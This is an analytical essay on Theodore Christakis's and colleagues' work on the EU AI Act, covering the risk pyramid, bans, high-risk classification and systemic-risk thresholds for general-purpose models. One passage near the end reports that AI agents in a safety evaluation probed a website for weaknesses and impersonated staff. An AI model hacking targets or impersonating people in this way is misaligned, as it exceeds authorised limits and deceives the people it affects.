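# Theodore Christakis on the design and implementation of the EU AI Act

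## Who is Theodore Christakis, and how does he read the AI Act's risk levels?

Theodore Christakis is a professor of international, European and digital law at University Grenoble Alpes in France. He directs the research chair behind AI-Regulation.com, a website on the law of artificial intelligence. According to the chair's page *What is AI-Regulation?*, he also shares a chair on responsible AI with Héber Arcolezi, a researcher at Inria, France's national computer science institute. Both chairs belong to MIAI, Grenoble's institute for AI research. *Théodore Christakis*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists public advisory roles he has held with the French National Digital Council, the French national committee on digital ethics and a British government council of experts on international data transfers.

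Most of Christakis's work concerns privacy and the movement of personal data across borders. A smaller part concerns the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act takes a risk-based approach, meaning that legal duties grow with the risk an AI system poses. Christakis has shown sympathy for that idea in data protection. One of his articles for the IAPP challenges what he calls the "zero risk" paradigm of European data protection authorities, and its title suggests a risk-based approach as a possible alternative.

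### What he has written about the Act

Christakis's fullest statement on the law is a seventeen-page paper, *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (Christakis and Karathanasis, 2024). In it, he and Theodoros Karathanasis, a doctor of European law and research fellow at the chair, try to fit the logic of the whole Act into one coloured pyramid, then explain it layer by layer. They don't mark who contributed which views, so the paper's views are attributed here to both. They dated it 8 March 2024, five days before the European Parliament voted on the law, and worked from a draft that still had provisional article numbers such as 52a. The final law has no Article 52a, so readers checking the paper against it need to match the old numbers to the new ones.

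In May 2021, a month after the first draft of the AI Act appeared, Christakis and colleagues at the chair published a report on what the draft would mean for facial recognition. The report followed a workshop they had held in April.

The pyramid paper has three companions, which help readers find their way around the Act and contain almost no opinion. In February 2024 the chair issued *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), a clickable table of contents to the draft. Shavine Menaf Sedik, a postgraduate student, prepared it for Christakis's class on AI governance. Her April update, *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), which Christakis supervised, used the final article numbers and marked what the negotiators had added to and cut from the original proposal. After the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal, Pankaj Raj of the chair worked on a last version, *EU AI Act with Interactive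 Table of Contents*.

Since then Christakis has mostly written about other things. MIAI's publication list includes his 2024 article on AI hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots produce, and the rights people have against them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In June 2026 he discussed AI health assistants and the privacy of chatbot conversations in a podcast interview, which the chair announced in *Professor Theodore Christakis Featured on the Masters of Privacy Podcast*. That same month, in *The Anthropic episode*, which does not mention the AI Act, Christakis (2026) argued that a US export order against the AI company Anthropic was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

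Christakis's colleagues also publish a good deal on the Act, and their work can easily be mistaken for his. MIAI lists two papers on the subject from 2025, one by Karathanasis alone and one by Karathanasis and Cornelia Kutterer, another fellow of the chair. Karathanasis also wrote the chair's contribution to a legal commentary on the Act, which the chair publicised in *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*.

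*Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), an opinion from CNPEN, the French digital ethics committee on which Christakis sat, probably doesn't count as his own view. The committee wanted the AI Act to treat as high-risk all generative AI systems, along with the foundation models (the large models underneath them) that companies put on the market. It made an exception for models that developers publish openly under a non-commercial licence, which would face only duties of transparency and evaluation. The opinion lists Christakis as a committee member, but not as part of the working group that wrote it or as one of the seven further contributors, and the plenary assembly adopted it as a collective text. In March 2024, a little over eight months later, he and Karathanasis placed even the most powerful foundation models one step below high risk.

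### The law and its four levels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. They were still working on it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission had defined only "AI systems". The Council added a category for general-purpose AI, and in 2023 the Parliament added another for foundation models. CNPEN complained at the time that the difference between these terms needed clarifying.

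Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. EU governments endorsed it unanimously on 2 February 2024, and the Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Legal experts then spent some weeks correcting the wording. The EU formally adopted the Act on 13 June 2024 (Contreras, 2025, *The AI Act makes an entrance*). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Ho-Dac, 2024, *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*), though most of its duties were to apply later.

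A company's obligations under the Act depend mainly on how it intends its AI to be used, and much less on the underlying technology. The Commission sorted uses into four risk levels.

The lowest level is minimal risk. Rémi Bourgeot, an economist, gave the standard example of a harmless spam filter in an interview with IRIS, a French think tank. The Act puts no specific duties on such a system, though the EU encourages companies to write voluntary codes of conduct. Christakis and Karathanasis stress that other laws still apply, so a spam filter that processes personal data must comply with the GDPR.

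The next level is limited risk, which includes a shop's customer service chatbot. The main duty is transparency, meaning people must know they are talking to a machine.

The high-risk level covers uses that can seriously harm someone's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies may sell these systems only under strict duties, including a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy.

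The Act bans AI uses at the top level, unacceptable risk, though some of these bans have exceptions. For instance, an employer may not use AI to read the emotions of staff except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally high-risk, and companies may offer it if they meet the strict duties. The same software can therefore fall under two different risk levels, depending on who uses it and on whom.

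### Two meanings in one slide

These four levels became famous through a pyramid diagram that the Commission drew in 2021. It has a green base for minimal risk, a yellow layer for limited risk (labelled "low risk" on the slide), an orange layer for high risk and a red tip for unacceptable risk. The diagram has no legal force, and as far as Christakis and Karathanasis knew, the Commission had never formally published it on its website. Commission officials showed the slide at workshops, including a webinar on 23 April 2021, two days after the Commission proposed the Act.

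Christakis and Karathanasis think the slide carries two messages at once.

The higher a use sits in the AI Act's risk pyramid, the more harm it could do and the stricter the rules. Christakis and his co-authors call this dimension "criticality". They note that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, proposed a "criticality pyramid" for regulating algorithmic systems in 2019, and they describe the European Commission's model as closely aligned with it. The earlier date and the resemblance make influence likely, but the paper cites no European Commission document that acknowledges it.

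Christakis and Karathanasis also find a message in the pyramid's width, and this reading is more original. They take the width of each layer to represent the number of AI applications in it. Most AI is green and faces no new rules, a significant number of applications are yellow and face only transparency duties, fewer are orange, and a handful are red. On this reading, the slide also served to reassure industry. Critics were warning that regulation would leave the EU unable to compete with the United States and China, and the Commission could answer with a picture in which the strict rules apply only to the narrow upper part.

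The authors openly present this second meaning as an inference. They "posit" it and write that the pyramid "wishes probably" to serve a dual purpose. The political setting supports their inference. The Commission was under attack for overregulation and wanted to present the law as friendly to innovation, so a slide that made strict regulation look rare would have suited it.

The rest of the support is weaker. The authors quote the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which accompanied the proposal and describes the rules as "not overly prescriptive". But that passage concerns national governments' freedom to organise their own market surveillance and promote innovation, not how many applications escape the rules. The shape of the diagram is not conclusive either. The authors themselves say the German commission used a pyramid to show criticality alone, and people draw pyramids for all sorts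 of hierarchies without meaning anything by the width.

Christakis and Karathanasis give no count of applications for any of the four levels, so their paper doesn't establish whether what the Commission wanted its audience to believe is true. They write only that a great number "is to be expected" in the green layer, which is plausible, since spam filters and similar applications are common. Even from an exact count, a company could learn little about its own burden. A firm whose only product ranks job applicants has the same burden however many harmless applications exist elsewhere.

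The pyramid can show both how serious a use is, by height, and how common it is, by width, only if the more serious uses are also rarer. In the 2021 proposal they were, or at least it was easy to assume so. A rare kind of AI in the middle of the scale would not fit, because the pyramid is wide at that height and a rare kind should get only a narrow band. The powerful general-purpose models that arrived during the negotiations raised this problem, and the authors' solution depends on treating width as a measure of how common a use is.

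### A landmark that leaves its readers lost

The 2024 paper is broadly favourable to the AI Act. Christakis and Karathanasis call the Act a landmark whose significance "cannot be overstated". They write that it could shape rules and practices far beyond Europe, just as, in their view, the GDPR changed data protection standards around the world.

They call this the "Brussels effect", a term from a 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Foreign companies that want to sell in the EU must follow EU rules, and many find it cheaper to run one compliant product everywhere than to maintain two. Foreign legislators copy a law that already exists and that their exporters already follow. The AI Act has the reach this requires. Ho-Dac, a professor of private law at the Université d'Artois, says its duties fall on organisations throughout the global value chain of any AI that reaches the EU market.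 In her subtitle, she asks whether the Act is on the way to becoming a world standard for trustworthy AI.

Christakis and Karathanasis are less careful in predicting the Act's global influence. Within a few sentences they move from the Act's ambition to have a Brussels effect, to the influence it "could" have, to the leadership that this effect "will" underline, without justifying the last step. Their comparison with the GDPR shows only that an EU law can have influence outside the EU. In March 2024 nobody could have known whether the AI Act would, since it was not yet in force. A footnote cites Almada and Radu's article "The Brussels Side-Effect", on how the Act can *reduce* the global reach of EU policy, but Christakis and Karathanasis do not discuss the article.

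They praise the draft but complain about its length. It ran to 252 pages of recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law), articles and annexes. Many of the practitioners they had talked to felt overwhelmed, and "lost" in the technicalities. They don't indicate how many people they asked or what those people did for a living, but the claim is easy to believe. They made the tables of contents and the pyramid in response, and offered the pyramid to students and "data and AI enthusiasts" as well as to professionals.

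The complaint also weakens the Commission's reassurance somewhat. Even if the pyramid's proportions are accurate and most AI sits in the green layer, free of new duties, a company still has to find out whether its product belongs there. That takes a minute for a spam filter. For software that helps a bank or a school make decisions about people, someone has to read the list of high-risk uses and its exemptions, then judge how both apply to the product, before the company can know whether it has any duties.

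## What weaknesses did Christakis see in the bans and the high-risk rules?

A company that wants to know where its product stands can start with the shortest list in the Act, the prohibited practices in Article 5. Negotiators lengthened that list, and Christakis and Karathanasis count four additions:

- inferring sensitive traits, such as race or religion, from biometric data
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
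- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- reading emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons

The lettering also changed between the draft, which the paper follows, and the final Act. Point (d) covered live facial recognition in the draft but covers crime prediction in the final Act. The table below matches the two versions, taking the final letters from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the current text.

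| Practice | Paper's draft | Final Article 5(1) | Added in negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | (a) | (a) | No |
| Exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation | (b) | (b) | No |
| Social scoring | (c) | (c) | No |
| Predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone | (da) | (d) | Yes |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | (db) | (e) | Yes |
| Reading emotions at work or in education | (dc) | (f) | Yes |
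| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | (ba) | (g) | Yes |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | (d) | (h) | No |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since inserted new points (ba) and (bb). From 2 December 2026, they ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new (ba) is unrelated to the paper's (ba).

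The biometric bans caused the most argument. The Commission wanted to ban police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. The Council wanted more exceptions and the Parliament wanted none, but the Commission's version largely prevailed. Police may use the technology to search for victims, prevent an imminent threat or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. The paper also mentions an exception for therapeutic services to the ban on inferring sensitive traits, but neither the draft text in its annex nor the final law contains one.

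### Proving manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques only if it meets three conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, it must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The Commission's proposed ban covered only subliminal techniques, and the Parliament got manipulative and deceptive ones added. Christakis and Karathanasis think the wording of the test partly offset this expansion, because an authority has to show both impaired judgement and a changed decision, in addition to harm. They cite a 2023 blog post on this point by Casaburo and Gugliotta of KU Leuven. They also note that the Act never defines "subliminal techniques".

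Suppose a lending app's chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer expires in ten minutes, and she takes out a loan she can't repay. The chat log proves the deception, and her debts are strong evidence of harm. But she needed money and might have borrowed even if the chatbot had told the truth.

The objection is sound, but the Act gives authorities more help than the paper suggests. The ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so if the company had tested the chatbot with and without the false deadline, the difference in borrowing would be good evidence of changed decisions, even if nobody could tell which customers had changed their minds. Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerability, might fit the case better. The Commission's proposal protected children and people with disabilities, and the Council extended it to people in a specific social or economic situation. Under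 point (b), an authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't have to show impaired judgement separately.

The 2026 ban on non-consensual sexual images avoids the problem because nobody has to reconstruct a victim's decision. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. That approach would be hard to apply to manipulation, because manipulation causes harm through somebody's choice.

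### Social scores and crime forecasts

Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Commission wanted to ban it only when it was done by public authorities or on their behalf. The final Article 5(1)(c) also applies to private bodies, a change that Christakis and Karathanasis describe as strengthening the ban.

The Act bans social scoring only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. They overstate this when they write that it bans "all" social scoring, whoever does it, though their next sentences make the limits clear. Their example of banned scoring is a system that looks for vulnerable children and marks parents down for trivial things such as missed medical appointments. A private equivalent would be a car insurer that raises a customer's premium because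 of late library books. The ban probably doesn't cover a bank that checks past loan repayments before granting a new loan, since the context is the same and the behaviour is relevant to the decision.

The authors criticize Article 5(1)(d), the crime-prediction ban, much more strongly. They call it "significantly weaker" than the version the Parliament voted for in June 2023 and make four complaints about it.

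- **Scope:** The ban concerns only the risk of criminal offences, which leaves room for harmful profiling in employment and financial services.
- **Exclusions:** AI may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime.
- **Clarity:** That assessment must rest on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", and the authors find the phrase ambiguous.
- **Enforcement:** Because the ban looks only at crime, enforcement may do little about invasions of privacy or social bias.

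The complaint about scope is the weakest. It is odd to expect a ban on predicting crime to protect people against unfair hiring, and the Act deals with hiring elsewhere. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung describe in *The European Union's AI Act*, includes recruitment, promotion, dismissal, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Companies may use AI for these purposes if they follow the high-risk rules. The social scoring ban may also cover some of the worst cases. Christakis and Karathanasis don't argue that the EU should have banned more of these uses outright, and they don't mention Annex III in this passage. Their complaint about enforcement mostly repeats the one about scope.

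They have a point about the exclusions but overstate it. They worry that police could use AI for risk assessments as long as it supports a human, but the Act also requires the human assessment to already rest on facts linked to a crime. A detective with footage of a suspect's car outside a burgled house could use AI to help weigh that evidence, but could not ask for a forecast based on the personality of a resident with no link to any crime.

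The complaint about clarity is the best of the four, because a lot depends on what counts as such a fact. It is unclear whether a neighbour's tip is objective and verifiable, or whether a phone call to a convicted burglar is "directly linked" to a burglary. The Commission issued guidelines on the prohibited practices in 2025, and EU countries must take its guidelines into account in their enforcement rules. But guidelines don't bind courts, which will have the final say on what the phrase means.

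Christakis and Karathanasis also miss two gaps that seem more serious. First, the ban covers only forecasts based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Police who add other evidence can therefore avoid the ban, and their tools then fall under Annex III, which lists tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. Second, the paper begins by saying that police use AI to profile "people and areas", but the ban covers only risk assessments of people, and the law enforcement entries in Annex III don't mention areas. Software used to choose which streets to patrol therefore appears to fall outside both the ban and Annex III, unless it also profiles individuals.

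### How a system becomes high-risk

AI can enter the high-risk class by two routes. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), the AI must be a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, or be such a product itself. The product must also need an outside body's assessment before sale. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route somewhat. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would count, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait at would normally not.

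The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count as high-risk. The Commission can update those uses, but only the EU's legislators can add an area.

Most of the resulting work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. It must manage risks throughout the system's life and check that the training data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell deployers how to interpret the output. It must also design the system to be accurate, robust, secure and open to human oversight.

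artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists the more administrative duties. The provider needs a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for staying compliant. Before sale it must put the system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and register the system. If something goes wrong later, it must correct it. These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for products.

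A legal commentary published by Wolters Kluwer covers these duties in detail, though Christakis did not write its chapters on Articles 16 and 17. Karathanasis wrote the one on Article 17, about quality management, and Stavros Tsipras, a former fellow of the chair, wrote the one on Article 16, according to *AI Regulation Researchers Contribute to AI Act Commentary*.

### The exemption

Christakis and Karathanasis call the exemption from Annex III the most notable change to the Commission's high-risk rules. It was Article 6(2a) in their draft and is now Article 6(3). A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act gives four conditions, and a system has to meet at least one:

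1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a human has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A provider that uses it must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks.

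The authors predict that "many" providers will claim the exemption to avoid the cost of the high-risk rules. They offer no data, and none could have existed in March 2024. Still, the incentive is obvious, since the provider makes the first decision about its own product. How many of those claims would be valid is a separate question, as the example of a tool that sorts CVs shows.

A hospital might buy software to rank 400 applicants for a nursing job, with a recruiter reading the top 30 applications and choosing whom to interview. Annex III lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates, so it covers this tool. The provider might claim the fourth condition by arguing that ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision.

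That claim should fail. The ranking determines which 370 applications nobody reads, so it materially influences the outcome. The tool also almost certainly profiles applicants. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work. Ranking nurses by how well they are likely to do the job closely fits that definition.

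The recruiter's involvement doesn't exempt the provider either. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, more than three months late, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Under the draft, recruitment tools may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also reads the draft as saying that high-risk systems must have human oversight, but that this oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

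A tool that only copied names, dates and qualifications from each CV into a standard form could qualify, because it would be doing a narrow procedural task and the recruiter would still read all 400 CVs. A tool that rejects everyone without a nursing licence is harder to classify. The check is mechanical, but it ends some applications, and a qualified nurse could miss out on the job if the tool misread a certificate. Freshfields explains that, under the draft, authorities must assess a system as a whole, so the provider can't solve its problem by selling the form-filler and the ranker as one product.

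A provider might also argue that its tool is harmless even though it meets none of the four conditions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines appear to reject any such general exemption. The guidelines were still a draft in late July 2026, when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the final version keeps this reading, the paper may well be right about how many providers will try to claim an exemption, but fewer will succeed than it implies. Providers who wrongly conclude that they are exempt also risk penalties, as Faegre Drinker (2026) points out.

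### Should providers judge themselves?

Christakis and Karathanasis worry that providers may argue their way out of the high-risk class. Smuha and Yeung think that providers also have too much power over systems that are classed as high-risk. A provider identifies the risks of its own system and judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", although other people will bear it. The provider can then carry out the conformity assessment itself for all Annex III systems except certain biometric ones. Christakis and Karathanasis mention the outside check for biometric systems but do not object to the lack of one for other systems.

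Smuha and Yeung support their criticism with evidence from product safety. They cite a study by Larson and Jordan, who found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. But recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look, and toys are very different from hiring tools. A second case shows that an outside check helps only if the checker examines the product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. An outside certifier had approved the company's quality system without having to inspect the implants.

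There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, and Smuha and Yeung set out its logic themselves. AI systems differ too much for one detailed rulebook, and a firm knows its own system better than a visiting inspector does. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledged delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks, so requiring outside checks for every recruitment tool could have caused long queues. An inspector would also face the same vague question as the provider about how much risk to a fundamental right is acceptable.

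But self-assessment works only if somebody catches the firms that get it wrong, and Smuha and Yeung's argument is strongest on this point. Authorities step in after a system is on sale, when they have reason to suspect a problem, rather than approving it beforehand. A nurse whom the software ranked 212th may never learn that it treated her unfairly, whereas parents can see that a toy has broken. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with most Annex III systems, but only if those systems are high-risk. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption therefore removes one of the ways she might have found out.

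The registration of exempted systems therefore matters more than it seems to, and it was nearly dropped. iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the May 2026 deal on the amendments, reports that negotiators restored the duty to register. The final law keeps the four conditions, the profiling rule and the documentation duty, but it deletes two of the items that providers of exempted systems had to enter in the registration form. Providers have to show their full reasoning only if a national authority asks to see it.

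## Did the risk-based approach survive general-purpose AI?

The high-risk rules depend on matching a product's purpose to a list. A chatbot has no single purpose, because the same model can write a poem, summarise a medical file or rank job applicants. The company that trained it may never learn which of these its customers use it for. The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI by its intended use, so it had no obvious place for such a model.

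Under that draft, the company that built a high-risk product carried the duties. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a firm that supplied that company with a ready-trained model only had to cooperate "as appropriate". The Commission was mostly thinking of narrow models, such as image classifiers, and expected the product's maker to get any information it needed from the supplier.

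### From the Council's text to the December deal

EU governments were the first to try to fill the gap. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed to exclude general-purpose AI explicitly. France, the next chair, instead proposed a new title that extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems if they were used in high-risk ways. The Council's final position, adopted under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, kept the French idea but left the details to a later act because governments disagreed about them. Kutterer notes that a provider could easily avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

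ChatGPT had come out a few days earlier. The Parliament was working more slowly, so it had time to react. In June 2023 it voted to regulate the models themselves. Every provider of a foundation model would have to involve independent experts and to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had used. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Parliament's text treated all providers equally.

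Some also proposed classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Christakis and Karathanasis report that these proposals met considerable opposition because most everyday uses of ChatGPT, such as writing fiction, are not high-risk.

The negotiators' compromise of December 2023 split general-purpose AI models into two classes. It gave all providers basic duties and gave providers of the most capable models further duties to manage risk. Kutterer traces this structure to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives every platform some duties and very large platforms more. The negotiators labelled the more capable class "systemic risk", a term that had not appeared in the Commission's, the Council's or the Parliament's version.

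### Two classes of model

The duties now depend on the class and, for less powerful models, on whether the developer releases the model as open source.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
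| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave. The copyright policy must ensure that the developer respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

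To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on how to use it, all under a free and open licence. The logic is that anyone can inspect an open model, so separate documentation matters less. But weights don't show what the developer trained the model on, which is a good reason to keep requiring the training summary and the copyright policy.

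Bommasani and colleagues count 25 requirements for general-purpose AI and find that most concern disclosure to authorities or other companies. Only the training summary has to be public, so outsiders will find it hard to check how well a developer has managed its model's risks.

### Counting to 10^25

A model belongs in the upper class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless its provider successfully argues otherwise.

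A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it was trained on). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and another four to work out how to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

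6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the threshold. Meta publishes the model's weights, but the open-source exemption doesn't apply to a model of this size.

A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it has. The provider may then argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of business users.

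The threshold's big practical advantage is that companies can apply it before a model exists. They plan large training runs well ahead, so they know roughly how much computation a model will use, but they can't test its capabilities until it has been trained. However, computation is a rough guide to capability. During the negotiations, proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer warned in January 2024 that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold would become outdated.

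### Did "systemic risk" save the pyramid?

Christakis and Karathanasis think the risk-based approach survived general-purpose AI. The new class let the negotiators add duties for a few powerful models without calling every use of ChatGPT high-risk. All other general-purpose models went into the yellow layer, which has more duties than it had in 2021.

The risk-based approach survived if "risk-based" means only that duties grow with risk. But in 2021 it also meant judging risk by use, and the rules for the new class don't do that. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold whether people use it to write poems or malware. The authors describe the older logic well, but they don't explain how it can remain intact when the new class departs from it.

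There is a good case for abandoning a test based on intended purpose, though. No company markets a model for designing nerve agents, so such a test would never cover a model that could help design one. The danger comes from what the model can do for someone who misuses it. Christakis and Karathanasis quote the Act's recital on these risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but leave it to a colleague, Stavros Tsipras, to discuss whether "systemic" is the right word.

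### Why put it below high risk?

The authors' most disputed choice was to place systemic risk one layer below high risk. At least one unnamed member of the chair wanted it above high risk, in a more alarming colour, because systemic harm could cascade through society. The authors accept that this order could make sense in other systems, but not in the AI Act's pyramid.

One of their reasons is that systemic harm may never happen, and they hope that developers' duties will keep it under control. But the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A model with a one in a thousand chance of helping somebody shut down a city's power supply could well be a greater risk than a hiring tool that is certain to treat a few applicants unfairly. The hope about duties doesn't separate the two classes either, since the Act also imposes duties meant to control the risks of high-risk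 systems.

Some of the uncertainty has also gone since 2024. The Act's recital lists offensive hacking among the risks of powerful models, and in October 2026 AI agents attempted it against a real target. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they accessed no private data. Models can do damage even if they are unreliable at ordinary work, as the best ones still are. When Epoch tested six of them on its own tasks, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it sets for employees.

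The authors also argue that systemic risk is conditional, while the Act defines high-risk uses clearly and classifies them "consistently". This is hard to reconcile with an exemption they mention in a footnote to the same passage, which lets providers of Annex III systems avoid the classification by arguing that their systems are not high-risk. Carey (2025) also points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act defines systemic risk but not high risk, and only lists the products and uses that count as high-risk. Still, the authors are right on the narrower point that a list is usually easier to apply than an abstract definition.

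Their best reason is that general-purpose models carry lighter duties. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale, and a general-purpose model doesn't need one. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. The paper's order is useful for a company that wants to know how heavy its burden will be.

Lawmakers may regulate a dangerous technology lightly because they want their own companies to build it, so lighter rules don't show that the models are less dangerous. The authors themselves mention the desire to avoid overregulation. Because the strictness of the rules for powerful models may not match the seriousness of the harm, a layer's height in the new pyramid shows only how strict its rules are.

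### How many models?

The last reason is the small number of models involved. In March 2024 Christakis and Karathanasis, relying on the Commission, wrote that only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had passed the threshold. They drew a very thin layer for such models because one of normal size would have made them look more common than high-risk applications.

The Commission did estimate how common high-risk uses would be, which supports their reading of the pyramid's width. Kutterer reports that the Commission's impact assessment put high-risk uses at no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications, and that the Commission offered this estimate to answer critics who warned of overregulation.

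But two models was probably too low a count even then. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large were also over the threshold, and all three came out before the paper was finished. By August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues had listed eight models from seven developers. Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22.

The number today must be higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

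The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to a change. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

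Even a few hundred models may be far fewer than the high-risk products on sale, so "thin layer" could remain an accurate description for years. But it compares the number of models with the number of applications. One model can be used in thousands of products, so counting it once doesn't show how many people it affects.

### One product in two layers

Suppose a software company builds a tool for ranking nurses on Llama 3.1-405B. The Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, so Meta must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The tool is high-risk because it is recruitment software, so the software company must also meet the duties for high-risk systems. If another company uses the same model to write bedtime stories, Meta's duties stay the same, but the story app is not high-risk.

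Christakis and Karathanasis write that the two categories are not mutually exclusive, and they expect several systems built on general-purpose models to end up in the high-risk class. This overlap weakens the case for stacking the categories in one pyramid, because one classifies models and the other classifies uses. A separate scale for models, beside the pyramid for uses, would show the nurse-ranking tool more accurately, and nobody would have to decide whether systemic risk belongs above or below high risk.

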